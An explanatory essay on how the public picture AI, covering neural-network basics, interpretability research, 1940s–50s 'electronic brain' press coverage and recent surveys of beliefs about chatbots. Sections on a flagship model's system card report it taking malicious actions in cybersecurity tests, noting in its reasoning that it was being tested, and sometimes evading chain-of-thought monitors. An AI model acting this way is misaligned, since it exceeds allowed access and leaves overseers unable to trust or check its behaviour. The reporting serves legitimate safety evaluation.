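# How the public and policymakers picture AI: black boxes, brain analogies and uncertainty

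## What experts know and do not know about a trained AI system

Most people who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, write about one or vote on a law about one have never studied how it works. They reason about it by comparing it with things they already know, such as a program that somebody wrote line by line, a database, a search engine or a brain. These comparisons give them a mental model, which is a working idea of how something functions that a person uses to explain and predict its behavior. Whether a mental model of AI misleads depends partly on how these systems actually work, and specialists know a great deal about some aspects of that and very little about others.

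The systems at the centre of current debate, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, called neurons after an old analogy with nerve cells. An automatic procedure called training sets the strengths of the connections between the units.

### From one neuron to billions of weights

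An artificial neuron does a small sum. Suppose it receives two inputs, 1 and 0. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, here 0.8 for the first and −0.5 for the second, and adds a further constant called a bias, here −0.2:

(1 × 0.8) + (0 × −0.5) − 0.2 = 0.6

Many networks then pass on a positive result unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The output here is 0.6. Swapping the inputs gives a sum of −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7, so the output is zero. With both inputs at 1, the sum is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.1. The first input therefore raises this neuron's output and the second lowers it, and anyone can work out why by hand.

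Training changes the weights. Suppose the right output for the inputs 1 and 0 is 1.0, so 0.6 is too low. Raising the first weight or the bias would raise the output. Changing the second weight would do nothing, because its input was zero. The training program calculates these effects with calculus and moves each number slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. One step might raise the first weight from 0.8 to 0.84 and the bias from −0.2 to −0.16, which raises the output to 0.68. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats the step a very large number of times on a very large number of examples.

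A language model contains many layers of such units, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, has about eight billion weights (the term usually covers the biases too). The arithmetic is no harder than before, but no person chose the numbers, and no single number has an obvious function.

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on human judgements of which answer is better. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The weights stay fixed after training ends, so an ordinary conversation does not alter them. Customers use a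 product that combines those weights with other software, which may add a search tool, a store of notes about the user or a filter on the answers.

Software engineers' shorthand for all this is "autocomplete". Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, defends the term as literally accurate, even for the later stages. It fits the first stage well, but it fits reinforcement learning less well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its newest flagship model, describes reinforcement learning in which the model practises reasoning at length in writing before it answers, and learns to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. Reinforcement learning rewards a result, and the steps that lead to it need not appear in the training text.

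### The recipe, the behaviour and the learned computation

The question whether experts understand AI runs together three kinds of knowledge.

Experts know a trained AI system's architecture, meaning how its units are arranged, as well as the training procedure and the objective that procedure optimises. Gyges points out that somebody had to write all of this as code for the system to run. Experts can also read every weight in the finished network and every intermediate number it produces.

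Experts know how a model behaves as far as they have tested it. Developers and outside evaluators give it thousands of tasks and record what happens. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra hard cybersecurity challenges inside a simulation. When the instructions left open whether the model could use the internet, it took malicious actions, such as attacks on the suppliers of open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled the internet out, it did so in 2 of 500. Nobody could have worked out either number by inspecting the model's weights, and a tester who had tried only the second wording would have formed a very different impression of the model.

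The product built around a model affects its test results as much as the wording does. Lin cites a genomics test on which a language model connected to scientific databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Test results are also weaker evidence when the model's written reasoning mentions being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples from Astra at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

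The third kind of knowledge is about the computation the network has learned, including which internal steps lead from a question to an answer and what the numbers along the way stand for. Experts know little about this. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

Addition shows that experts can know how a model was trained without knowing what method it learned. Nobody programs a language model to add. Its training text contains sums, but it cannot memorise every possible sum, so training has to find some method that works. Research that Gyges summarises suggests that the models represent whole numbers as positions on a circle or helix and add them by rotation. When asked how it got the answer, however, the same kind of model describes carrying digits in the way that schools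 teach. This explanation is fluent and plausible but wrong, which is a serious practical obstacle because asking the model is the first thing most people would try.

Experts can have every number in a trained AI system and still not understand how it works, because understanding comes at different levels. Quantum physics covers every atom of a car's differential, but a lecture on quantum fields would not explain how the differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds. The example comes from *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They contrast trained AI with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, which also contained numbers and generated many more as it ran. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Deep Blue's engineers could have stated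 exactly what each number meant, could have predicted with some confidence what changing one would do, and would not have included a part without knowing what it was for.

The builders of the chess computer Deep Blue understood all its parts but could not foresee its moves in a game, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they could explain why it preferred one move to another, in terms of factors they had chosen to count. The builders of a language model have no comparable explanation for what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that interpretability, the research that tries to explain what the numbers inside a trained network represent and compute, has reached less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders had. They say they did not calculate this figure, and a low figure helps their case for alarm. Gyges, who writes with much less alarm, also finds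 that people can precisely explain only a very small number of the things a language model does.

### Why a model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9

In 2024 internet users noticed that leading chatbots wrongly said 9.11 is bigger than 9.9 and gave reasons when pressed. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, used the error to demonstrate a tool for looking inside Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

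The groundwork was a catalogue describing every neuron in the model, which Choi, Huang and colleagues released in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). For each neuron, they gathered the passages of text on which its value rose highest, and a second AI model wrote a short English description of the pattern. They reported that, on automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

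The team asked the model the question and got the wrong answer. They then looked up which neurons had been most active, especially at the word "bigger". In the catalogue, some of the strongest had descriptions that concerned the attacks of September 11, dates in general, or Bible verses. This could help explain the error, because 9/11 comes after 9/9 in a calendar and verse 11 comes after verse 9 in a Bible chapter. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and verses and asked again, the model answered correctly.

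The suppression gave the researchers evidence that activity associated with dates and verses helped to cause this particular mistake and did not merely coincide with it. Yudkowsky, who saw the demonstration, writes that he had never before seen anyone trace a fault in a language model's processing to an internal influence and remove it.

The result leaves most of the process unexplained, including how the model compares two decimals when it gets them right and why training tied these neurons to this question. The descriptions also summarize only the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, so a neuron labeled "Bible verses" may have other functions on other text. Yudkowsky compares this with a five-line Python program, where the same fault would be trivial to find and fix.

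Researchers have worked out more of the mechanism itself for an easier problem. Hanna, Liu and Variengien gave GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" and studied how it completes the second date with a later year. They traced part of the computation to particular neurons. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, still describes the mechanism as only partially reverse-engineered, and this research covers one kind of sentence in one small model.

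### Interpretability in 2025 and 2026

Researchers studying the inner workings of AI models first hoped to find one neuron per concept and mostly failed. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons, which they call features, and with automatic methods for extracting them. In the best-known example, from 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature in their model Claude that was active when the text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced the feature to a high value, Claude brought up the bridge whether or not it made sense. The experiment is good evidence about what that feature does, but it does not explain how Claude composes a sentence about a bridge or anything else.

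Hopes for mechanistic interpretability had faded by 2024 and 2025, according to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide from Astral Codex Ten. Different teams produced different maps of the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" turned out to respond to vaguely awe-inspiring passages and sometimes to text with no visible connection to religion. Attempts to use the maps, for instance to detect lying, generally did no better than simpler techniques.

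Technical papers from 2026 reach much the same conclusion. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds that existing methods explain only parts of processes, and that those processes are simpler than the abilities people most want explained. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of the successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and cites another paper's criticism that few findings have led to concrete improvements in performance. The reliance on narrow tasks is a problem because companies now sell models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer and meet inputs that nobody fixed in advance. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

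In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who had earlier worked at OpenAI, published an essay arguing that neural networks are far easier to understand than his field believes. His best example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both animal faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers have long cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's muzzle.

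He backs this with counts. In 2023 his project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in a model called GPT-2 XL. He now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of those neurons have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he puts the figure near 90%, counting each neuron's upward and downward responses separately. These figures do not measure the same thing, and Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the reactions, against reading them as a rise from 1.7% to 90%.

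Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He considers Cammarata's standard for a single meaning too loose. More fundamentally, he argues that a neuron with a clear meaning may do something quite different in combination with others, so labelling every neuron does not guarantee a complete picture. That objection seems right even if all of Cammarata's labels hold up, though the labels would still be a large step towards an explanation. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis and promises a technical paper. His employer, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, has a commercial interest in whether he is right.

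Many recent models write out their reasoning in words before they answer. While interpretability developed, AI companies came to rely on this text, called the chain of thought, which is easier to read than a model's internal computation. A person or a second model can check it for signs of misconduct without examining the weights. This works only as long as the written reasoning reveals what matters, and the addition example shows that a model's words may not match its computation.

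OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, compared with earlier models. The main reason is that Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning. It can also accomplish many more tasks than its predecessors without written reasoning, and it has more control over what its reasoning contains. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

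OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary for the same launch, adds that the worrying findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the system card also reports tests where nobody encouraged evasion. In these, monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, though monitors that saw only its actions did better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model that go beyond its chain of thought. A newer model can evidently be harder to inspect than an older one, so understanding does not necessarily improve with each generation.

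### Opacity, secrecy and lack of training

People call AI systems "black boxes" for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

One is technical opacity, which means that nobody can explain the system's behaviour from its inner workings, even with access to every number in it. Only research can help with this. In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, a researcher on image models, objects to the usual term "black box" and prefers "glass box", because he and his colleagues can see all the weights but do not yet know what they mean.

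Commercial secrecy is a separate matter. A company may keep its weights, training data or written reasoning from outsiders, but it could decide to release them or be required to by law. When Apollo Research wanted a comparison for its results on Astra, it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for some of its figures because it had no access to the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that avoids certain political topics or repeats the official line on them. Because its weights are public, independent groups could establish that part of the censorship is in the weights and part is in filters added by the company's app. Outsiders cannot distinguish the two in a closed model. Publishing the weights still did not make R1 transparent in Fel's sense, and the same is true of Llama.

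A system may also baffle someone merely because that person has never studied it. Most drivers cannot explain their car's engine, but a mechanic can, and a course or a good book would close the gap. For the recipe of a neural network the situation is the same. For the learned computation there is no mechanic to ask. Somebody who assumes that there must be one has made a reasonable inference from every other machine in the house. (Whether "nobody understands AI" is a fair way to put this is a matter of dispute.)

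### How a wrong mental model can be useful

A mental model can be useful without being true, as long as its predictions are good enough in the situations where someone uses it. Lin uses the term "folk theories" of language models for the intuitive and often unspoken explanations that guide how people act towards a technology. The term refers to how people explain the technology, not how educated they are, so a researcher or a legislator may hold a folk theory alongside a technical account. Each of the six misconceptions he examines starts from something true.

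People who think of a model as autocomplete are prepared for fluent text that may be false, but not for a model that looks things up, runs programs and acts on the results. Those who think of it as a database rightly expect that it can sometimes reproduce a famous passage word for word, but they also assume that everything it writes is a copy of something, which is wrong. Thinking of a model as a person can be useful too. Gyges notes that models tend to work better when the user is polite, and that it often helps to treat a model that goes wrong as if it were confused and to explain the problem to it. But thinking this way can mislead users into believing the model's account of how it did a sum, which may be wrong.

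Engineers also use things they do not fully understand. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* recalls that steam engines ran long before anyone had a theory that explained them, and Gyges makes the same point about medicines whose molecular action remains unclear. A rough understanding and some experience are enough for everyday purposes.

A picture of AI can mislead people when they use it to make a decision it does not fit. A user who believes that a chatbot learns from every conversation may correct an error once and assume that the model has learned the correction. In fact the weights have not changed, and any lasting record is in a separate store that the product maintains. An official who thinks of safety training as a filter on a neutral machine may expect that removing it would leave the machine otherwise unchanged. But the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 was in the weights,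 and the groups that wanted to undo it had to train the model again on different answers or find and edit the weights responsible.

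## How computers came to be described as brains

The units of a neural network are called "neurons" because of a 1943 paper about nerve cells by Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematician. They wanted to describe nervous activity in terms of logic. Because a nerve cell either fires or stays silent, much as a statement is either true or false, they treated the firing of each cell as a statement, and a network of cells as a set of statements joined by "and", "or" and "not".

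*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) makes five assumptions that simplify how real nerve cells behave. A cell fires fully or not at all. It fires when a fixed number of its inputs are active at nearly the same time, regardless of its earlier activity. The only significant delay occurs at the junctions between cells. A single active inhibitory input stops a cell from firing. The structure of the network never changes.

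The last assumption seems to rule out learning, which McCulloch and Pitts regarded as a lasting change in the network. They addressed this by proving that a fixed network containing loops can replace one whose connections change. But they added that neither of them considered this formal equivalence "a factual explanation".

McCulloch and Pitts were equally careful with their worked example, an illusion of temperature. A cold object can feel hot if it touches the skin for only a moment, but feels only cold if it stays there. In their network, the neuron for the sensation of heat fires if the cold receptor was active at one moment and silent at the next. The neuron for cold fires if the receptor was active for two moments running. This reproduces the illusion, but they pointed out that other assumptions about the receptors would lead to different networks that reproduce it too, so they could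 match what a nervous system does without knowing how it does it.

Elsewhere in the paper they went much further, claiming that activity in a nerve network accounts for every idea and sensation, and that the basic relations in psychology are those of two-valued logic. They also stated that their networks, if given a tape for storage, could compute exactly the same things as a Turing machine, a mathematical description of a general-purpose computer. So one formalism covered both brains and computers before the public had heard of an electronic computer.

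Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that historians and scientists often call the 1943 paper a landmark. Its model did not last as a description of nerve cells. According to The Conversation, McCulloch and Pitts later abandoned the model, while early computer scientists adapted it for designing logic circuits and kept the biological names. The term "neural network" therefore reflects where some of the mathematics came from, and is poor evidence that a modern network works like a brain.

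### The "giant brains" of the 1940s

Newspaper readers met the comparison between computers and brains through ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, which did not learn. The US Army had paid for the 30-ton calculator during the war to work out the paths of shells. Its makers demonstrated it to the press in Philadelphia on February 14, 1946. The mathematician Arthur Burks pushed a button, and ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in one second. It then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds. The shell would have taken 30 seconds to land, and a person with a desk calculator needed three days to do the same calculation.

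The War Department called ENIAC a "general purpose computing machine" in *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946). Many newspapers called it a brain. The New York Herald Tribune's headline was "Electronic 'Brain' Computes 100-Year Problem in 2 Hours", and the Philadelphia Evening Bulletin announced that a 30-ton electronic brain "Thinks Faster than Einstein". Time magazine wrote of the "latest and greatest mechanical brain", as though its readers already knew of earlier ones.

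Most of these headlines come from a collection by C. Dianne Martin, a computer scientist at George Washington University. *ENIAC* (Martin, 1995) draws largely on her 1993 study, *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine*. She worked from 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947, which she found among the court papers of a lawsuit between two computer companies. She mostly analysed the headlines alone, because casual readers often see nothing else, and sorted them by the nouns, adjectives and verbs they applied to the machine. "Brain" and "robot" kept appearing, but so did "calculator" and "computer", as in the New York Times headline "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering". Martin prints many examples of each type but no totals, so her article shows that brain headlines were common but not what share of the coverage they made up.

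The people who built the machines objected to the comparison almost at once. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, told the Baltimore Sun that the machine did not replace original human thinking. When a high-school student wrote to him about doing algebra on a computer, he replied that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic", and that a person had to decide which arithmetic it should do. The programmed-software model, the belief that people deliberately specify each thing a machine does, was correct for ENIAC.

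The British physicist Douglas Hartree published a sober description of ENIAC in Nature in October 1946. The Times of London reported on it under the headline "An Electronic Brain". Hartree complained, and the paper printed his letter under a heading that called the phrase misleading and added "No Substitute for Thought". But on November 6 the British government's own department of scientific research also used the word, promising "a New Automatic Brain" in the title of a press release about a planned computer.

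Three years later, the comparison appeared in a popular book, *Giant Brains or Machines That Think* (Berkeley, 1949), which opened with the claim that the new machines came closer to "a brain that thinks" than any machine had before 1940. Despite the title, Edmund Berkeley, a mathematician and actuary, gave little space to the question of whether computers could think, according to History of Information's *Edmund Berkeley Publishes "Giant Brains," the First Popular Book on Electronic Computers*. After a first chapter on that question, he moved on to systems for handling information, the design of a very simple mechanical brain, and punch-card calculators. A reader who finished the book would have learned how such machines worked.

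### What the perceptron did in 1958

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, gave the comparison a better foundation. He took his artificial neuron from McCulloch and Pitts but let activity alter the network. His perceptron had sensory units that received an image, association units connected to them largely at random, and response units that were typically either on or off. At first the responses to an image were random. With further exposure, changes among the association units made each response more specific to one class of image. The *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958), published by the Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, gave squares, clouds, trees and people as examples of such classes.

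On July 7, 1958, the Office of Naval Research held a press conference in Washington, where Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron using a conventional program that simulated a small learning network on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer. No purpose-built perceptron existed yet, and the Office wrote in its newsletter that month that the pilot model was about a year from completion. It explained that the IBM 704 went through the connections and association units one at a time and calculated the signals that a physical network would have sent in response to a series of shapes.

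The New York Times ran its story the next day under the headline "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". It reported that the Navy expected the eventual computer to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", according to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), a history of the perceptron. Nothing in the demonstration had to do with walking, reproduction or consciousness. On July 13 the Times followed with "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", the headline that opens Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*. In the trade press, Research & Engineering (1958) ran the headline "Thinking Computers Coming" that summer.

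In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) compared the reporters who covered his work in 1958 to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and quoted an Oklahoma newspaper's headline, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". He thought the coverage had damaged the project's standing among scientists, though he also blamed the lack of mathematical rigour in his early reports.

The press's claims about the perceptron had some basis in what Rosenblatt and the Navy published. In his laboratory's magazine in the summer of 1958, Rosenblatt (1958) referred to science fiction's machines with human qualities and wrote that the world was "about to witness the birth of such a machine". The line introducing his article described something that "responds like the human mind". The Navy's newsletter was more technical and listed several ways in which the perceptron was simpler than a nervous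 system, but it also claimed that the perceptron could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". By 1962 Rosenblatt was describing the perceptron as one part of an experiment that also needed an environment and either an experimenter or an automatic mechanism to reinforce its memory by fixed rules.

Rosenblatt's considered position was that a perceptron is "first and foremost a brain model" and not an invention for recognising patterns. By a brain model he meant a system with known properties, proposed as an account of the biological brain, whose properties are unknown. He admitted that the perceptron left a great deal out, but unlike the brain it could be analysed, and he hoped it would help to explain the brain. When people today call a language model a kind of brain, they are using the brain to explain the machine, although neither is well understood.

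### Useful tools and thinking machines

By the early 1960s popular writers were describing computers as both instruments and brains. The first chapter of *Computers*, a general introduction from about 1962, is titled "The Machines We Think With", which presents the computer as an instrument. A few lines into the text, the book refers to electronic brains and then to "these thinking machines", but it puts quotation marks only around the word "brains".

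Robert S. Lee found something similar in American public opinion in a 1963 survey, which he published in 1970 as *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution*. Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements about computers, and Lee looked for groups of statements that the same people tended to agree with. He found two groups, one describing the computer as a beneficial tool that served human purposes and the other describing it as a more or less autonomous "awesome thinking machine".

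The two attitudes were statistically independent, so a person's score on one did not predict their score on the other. Someone could regard the computer as a useful tool and also believe that it thought, or hold neither view. The tool attitude accounted for more of the variation in the answers, which means that people differed more on it than on the other attitude, not that more people held it.

Martin reproduces five of the statements behind the second attitude: that computers can think as a human being thinks, that they make people feel machines can be smarter than people, that there is no limit to what they can do, that they are strange and frightening, and that they are so amazing that they stagger the imagination. Only the first is plainly a belief about thinking. The last two are about emotion, and a person could find a room-sized calculator staggering without believing that it had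 a mind. One statement also used the phrase "electronic brain machines", so the questionnaire used the language of the headlines. Lee's respondents certainly recognised the phrase by 1963, but it is harder to know how many would have used it unprompted.

### Whether the headlines caused the belief

Martin argues that the press shaped the public's early attitudes to computers. She points out that the statements people agreed with in 1963 match the images newspapers had been printing since 1946. She adds that surveys in 1971, 1981 and 1991 still found a significant number of people who saw computers as awesome thinking machines. Hardly anyone had used a computer in 1946, so newspapers probably supplied much of what people knew about them.

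The match would appear whether or not Martin is right. Journalists may have chosen "brain" because their readers already thought of calculation as a mental activity. Until then, a "computer" had been a person who did sums for a living. Science fiction had also prepared readers for the idea, and Martin herself compares the photographs of ENIAC with Fritz Lang's 1927 film *Metropolis*. She offers no survey from before the press conference and no comparison between people who read the coverage and people who missed it. Without either, nobody can separate the effect of the words from the effect of the machine, which had done three days' work in 20 seconds.

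Martin cites the communications researcher Joseph Klapper, who argued that the press contributes to public attitudes but is not their primary cause, because readers interpret what they see through what they already believe. Her own conclusions go much further. She suggests that the excitement of 1946 helped computers spread, and also that the image of the thinking machine may have slowed their acceptance in workplaces. Both could be true of different people at different times, but an explanation that fits both enthusiasm and reluctance equally well is hard to test against the record.

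The later surveys are also less uniform than her summary implies. When students at an Australian university answered Lee's questions, a fear that computers would take jobs and dehumanise life accounted for most of the variation, and this was not one of Lee's two attitudes. Newspapers had been calling computers electronic brains for a quarter of a century when the Government of Canada (1972) ran its survey, yet 60% of respondents saw the computer as an efficient mathematical machine and only 16% as an intelligent one. That survey differs from Lee's in wording and country, so the two cannot be compared to measure change since 1963.

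First-hand experience can hardly explain it, since only 13% of the Canadians reported any direct contact with a computer. But 72% had come across something at home that a computer had printed, and they most readily identified bills as a computer's work.

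## What surveys show about the public's picture of AI

The Canadians who answered the government's 1972 survey had rarely used a computer, but by August 2025, 58% of American adults had at least tried an AI chatbot. That month, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling company Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how such chatbots work. They weighted the sample to match the adult population and gave a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Their report dealt mainly with attitudes, but they published the full data, and Mishra (2026) analysed the answers about how chatbots work in *How do people think AI works?*.

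### What a chatbot does with a question

Most respondents (86%) knew that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text. The rest thought that it mainly plays video games (5%), controls robots (5%) or manages spreadsheets (4%).

Far fewer knew how it produces the text. Asked what the system is doing when it responds to a question, 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the answer Mishra counts as correct, that it guesses what words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

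The 28% who answered correctly is within the margin of error of the 25% expected from random guessing among four answers. But people cannot have been guessing at random, because 45% chose the database and only 6% chose the hidden human. Many seem to have had a definite picture of AI as retrieving answers from a database.

The pollsters also asked how AI systems learn to write. Only the 39% who said the systems read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles chose the best answer. Another 33% thought programmers wrote rules for how to write, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. Together, 56% chose an answer in which people supply the content by hand, a version of the programmed-software model.

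Some of the answers scored as wrong were partly right. Respondents who pictured people typing in answers were describing a real but much smaller part of the process, the later training on example answers. A chatbot with a search tool does look things up, though the model still composes the reply, and the question had no option for a system that does both. The word "guessing" may also have put some people off, because it sounds too negative for a product that is often right.

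Regular users did no better than anyone else on the question about how chatbots answer. Mishra found that 27% of them chose word prediction and 44% chose the database. They did better on the question about how AI learns to write, as did college graduates and the youngest adults, while older people leaned towards rules written by programmers. Regular users may have done worse on the first question because a chatbot looks much like a search engine, where the user types a question and gets an answer. Using a chatbot wouldn't correct the idea of a database, but anyone who follows the news may have read that AI companies train on books and articles.

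Mishra worries that people who believe in the database will trust a chatbot too much, because they think it is retrieving verified facts. He also reports that only 51% of respondents knew what it means for an AI system to "hallucinate", and infers that the other half do not know that it can make things up. (Some 21% thought that it creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions have overwhelmed it.)

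That inference goes too far, because the question tested whether people knew a piece of jargon. Two months later, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 US adults about the same idea in ordinary words. Of these, 74.4% agreed that an AI system might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, although only 46.6% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate". People tend to agree with survey statements, which may have inflated the first figure. But that tendency would not explain why 67.6% disagreed with the statement that an AI system connected to the internet will never make things up.

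Many people must therefore know that chatbots make mistakes and also believe that they use a database. These beliefs are consistent, since databases contain mistakes too, but the database picture can still mislead people about what kind of mistake to expect. Someone who imagines a database will expect an outdated entry but perhaps not the title of a book that doesn't exist.

### What people compare AI to

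In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) let people describe AI in their own words instead of choosing from a list of answers. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, but lost four of the sixteen months to technical problems. They asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?", and participants completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". The researchers stressed that there were no wrong answers and that they were less interested in accuracy than in how people were thinking.

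Participants in 2023 could have asked ChatGPT for a metaphor, so the researchers disabled copying and pasting and discarded 276 responses that closely resembled ChatGPT's own. This left 11,790 responses.

To sort the responses, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A clustering program then put about 80% of the responses into 50 groups. The researchers discussed these groups and merged them by theme until they agreed on 20 themes. For example, they combined a group about stringing ideas together with one about a chef combining ingredients, and named the result "synthesizer". Finally, they assigned each leftover response to the theme it most resembled, if the resemblance was close enough, which left about one response in ten without a theme.

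The most common themes were a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Assistants and robots made up 8% each, and computers 7%. Libraries and forces shaping the future made up 5% each, and genies, mirrors and children made up 4% each. Smaller groups compared AI to a teacher, a friend, a pet, the ocean or a god. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared it to a thief.

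A minority of responses therefore compared AI to a brain. The brain tied with the most popular single theme, but comparisons with software, machines and stores of information (the tool, search engine, computer and library themes) made up about 32% of all responses, roughly three times the brain's share. The brain's share did not change statistically significantly over the period.

Even people who mentioned a brain were often not describing how AI works. One called it an external brain that helps you solve problems, which is close to calling it a tool. Another compared it to a human brain without emotions or distracting information. The "computer" theme also includes responses that mention thinking or the mind. One described AI as a computer actively thinking, and another called it a computerised evolution of the human mind. The researchers partly chose where to draw the lines between themes,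 and a different team might have arrived at a share for the brain theme that was a few points higher or lower.

### Human-likeness, warmth and trust

Cheng and colleagues also measured how anthropomorphic each metaphor is, meaning how far it attributes human qualities to AI. They used a language model to estimate which pronouns fit the metaphor. For "AI is a teacher", they compared the probability of "he" or "she" in place of "AI" with the probability of "it". The metaphor counts as anthropomorphic if the human pronouns are more probable.

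By this measure, the share of anthropomorphic metaphors rose by 34% over the period in relative terms, so a share of 30%, for example, would have become about 40%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers, search engines and mirrors became less common. The researchers also scored each response for warmth and competence by comparing it with lists of words that earlier studies had linked to those qualities. Warmth rose by 41%, but competence fell by 8%.

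The result measures the comparisons people choose more than what they believe. A person who compares AI to a teacher may only mean that it explains things well. The pronoun test would also probably count "AI is a brain" as non-human, because "it is a brain" is a likelier sentence than "she is a brain". The rise in human-likeness is therefore not evidence that the brain analogy became more common. Because new people answered each month, the figures also cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

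People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who compared it to a thief tended to be less trusting and less willing. These links held after the researchers controlled for age, gender, ethnicity, how much people used AI, and how warm, competent and human-like their metaphors were.

The metaphor a person uses for AI is a modest clue to how much they trust it, and most of the differences in trust between people have other causes. Demographic details, the month of the survey and the use of AI tools alone accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 metaphor themes added 3 percentage points, and scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence added another 6. For willingness to use AI, the corresponding figures were 10%, 2 points and 5 points. The researchers write in their summary that metaphors and perceptions "strongly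 predict" trust, and cite a figure of 21% of the variation (18% for willingness to use AI), but these figures are for the whole statistical model, including demographics, survey month and use of AI tools.

It is also unclear whether people's metaphors affect their trust in AI or the reverse. Someone who already trusts AI may choose a flattering metaphor, and Cheng and colleagues say that their data cannot establish cause and effect. Participants also gave their metaphor just before they answered the questions about trust, so writing "a brain" or "a thief" may have influenced their answers. Randomised experiments on how AI is described are better suited to settling the question.

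### How one person can give both answers

The two studies seem to disagree. In one, almost half the public thinks of AI as a database. In the other, search engines and libraries together make up only 14% of the metaphors, and brain metaphors are as common as tool metaphors.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. Searchlight and Tavern asked how AI works and offered a short list of answers that didn't include the brain, so their results can't show how many people think of one. Cheng and colleagues asked people to compare AI to something and told them not to worry about accuracy. Such a comparison can rest on any shared trait, such as being clever, useful or knowledgeable. The same person could sincerely compare AI to a brain and then, when asked what happens after someone types a question, say that it looks up the answer.

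Some of the metaphors also include a mechanism, often retrieval. One participant described a computer system that stores every item of data under keywords and pulls up the data when someone types one. Another imagined Google pretending to be human and giving out the top results instead of linking to them. These participants would presumably have chosen the database in the other survey.

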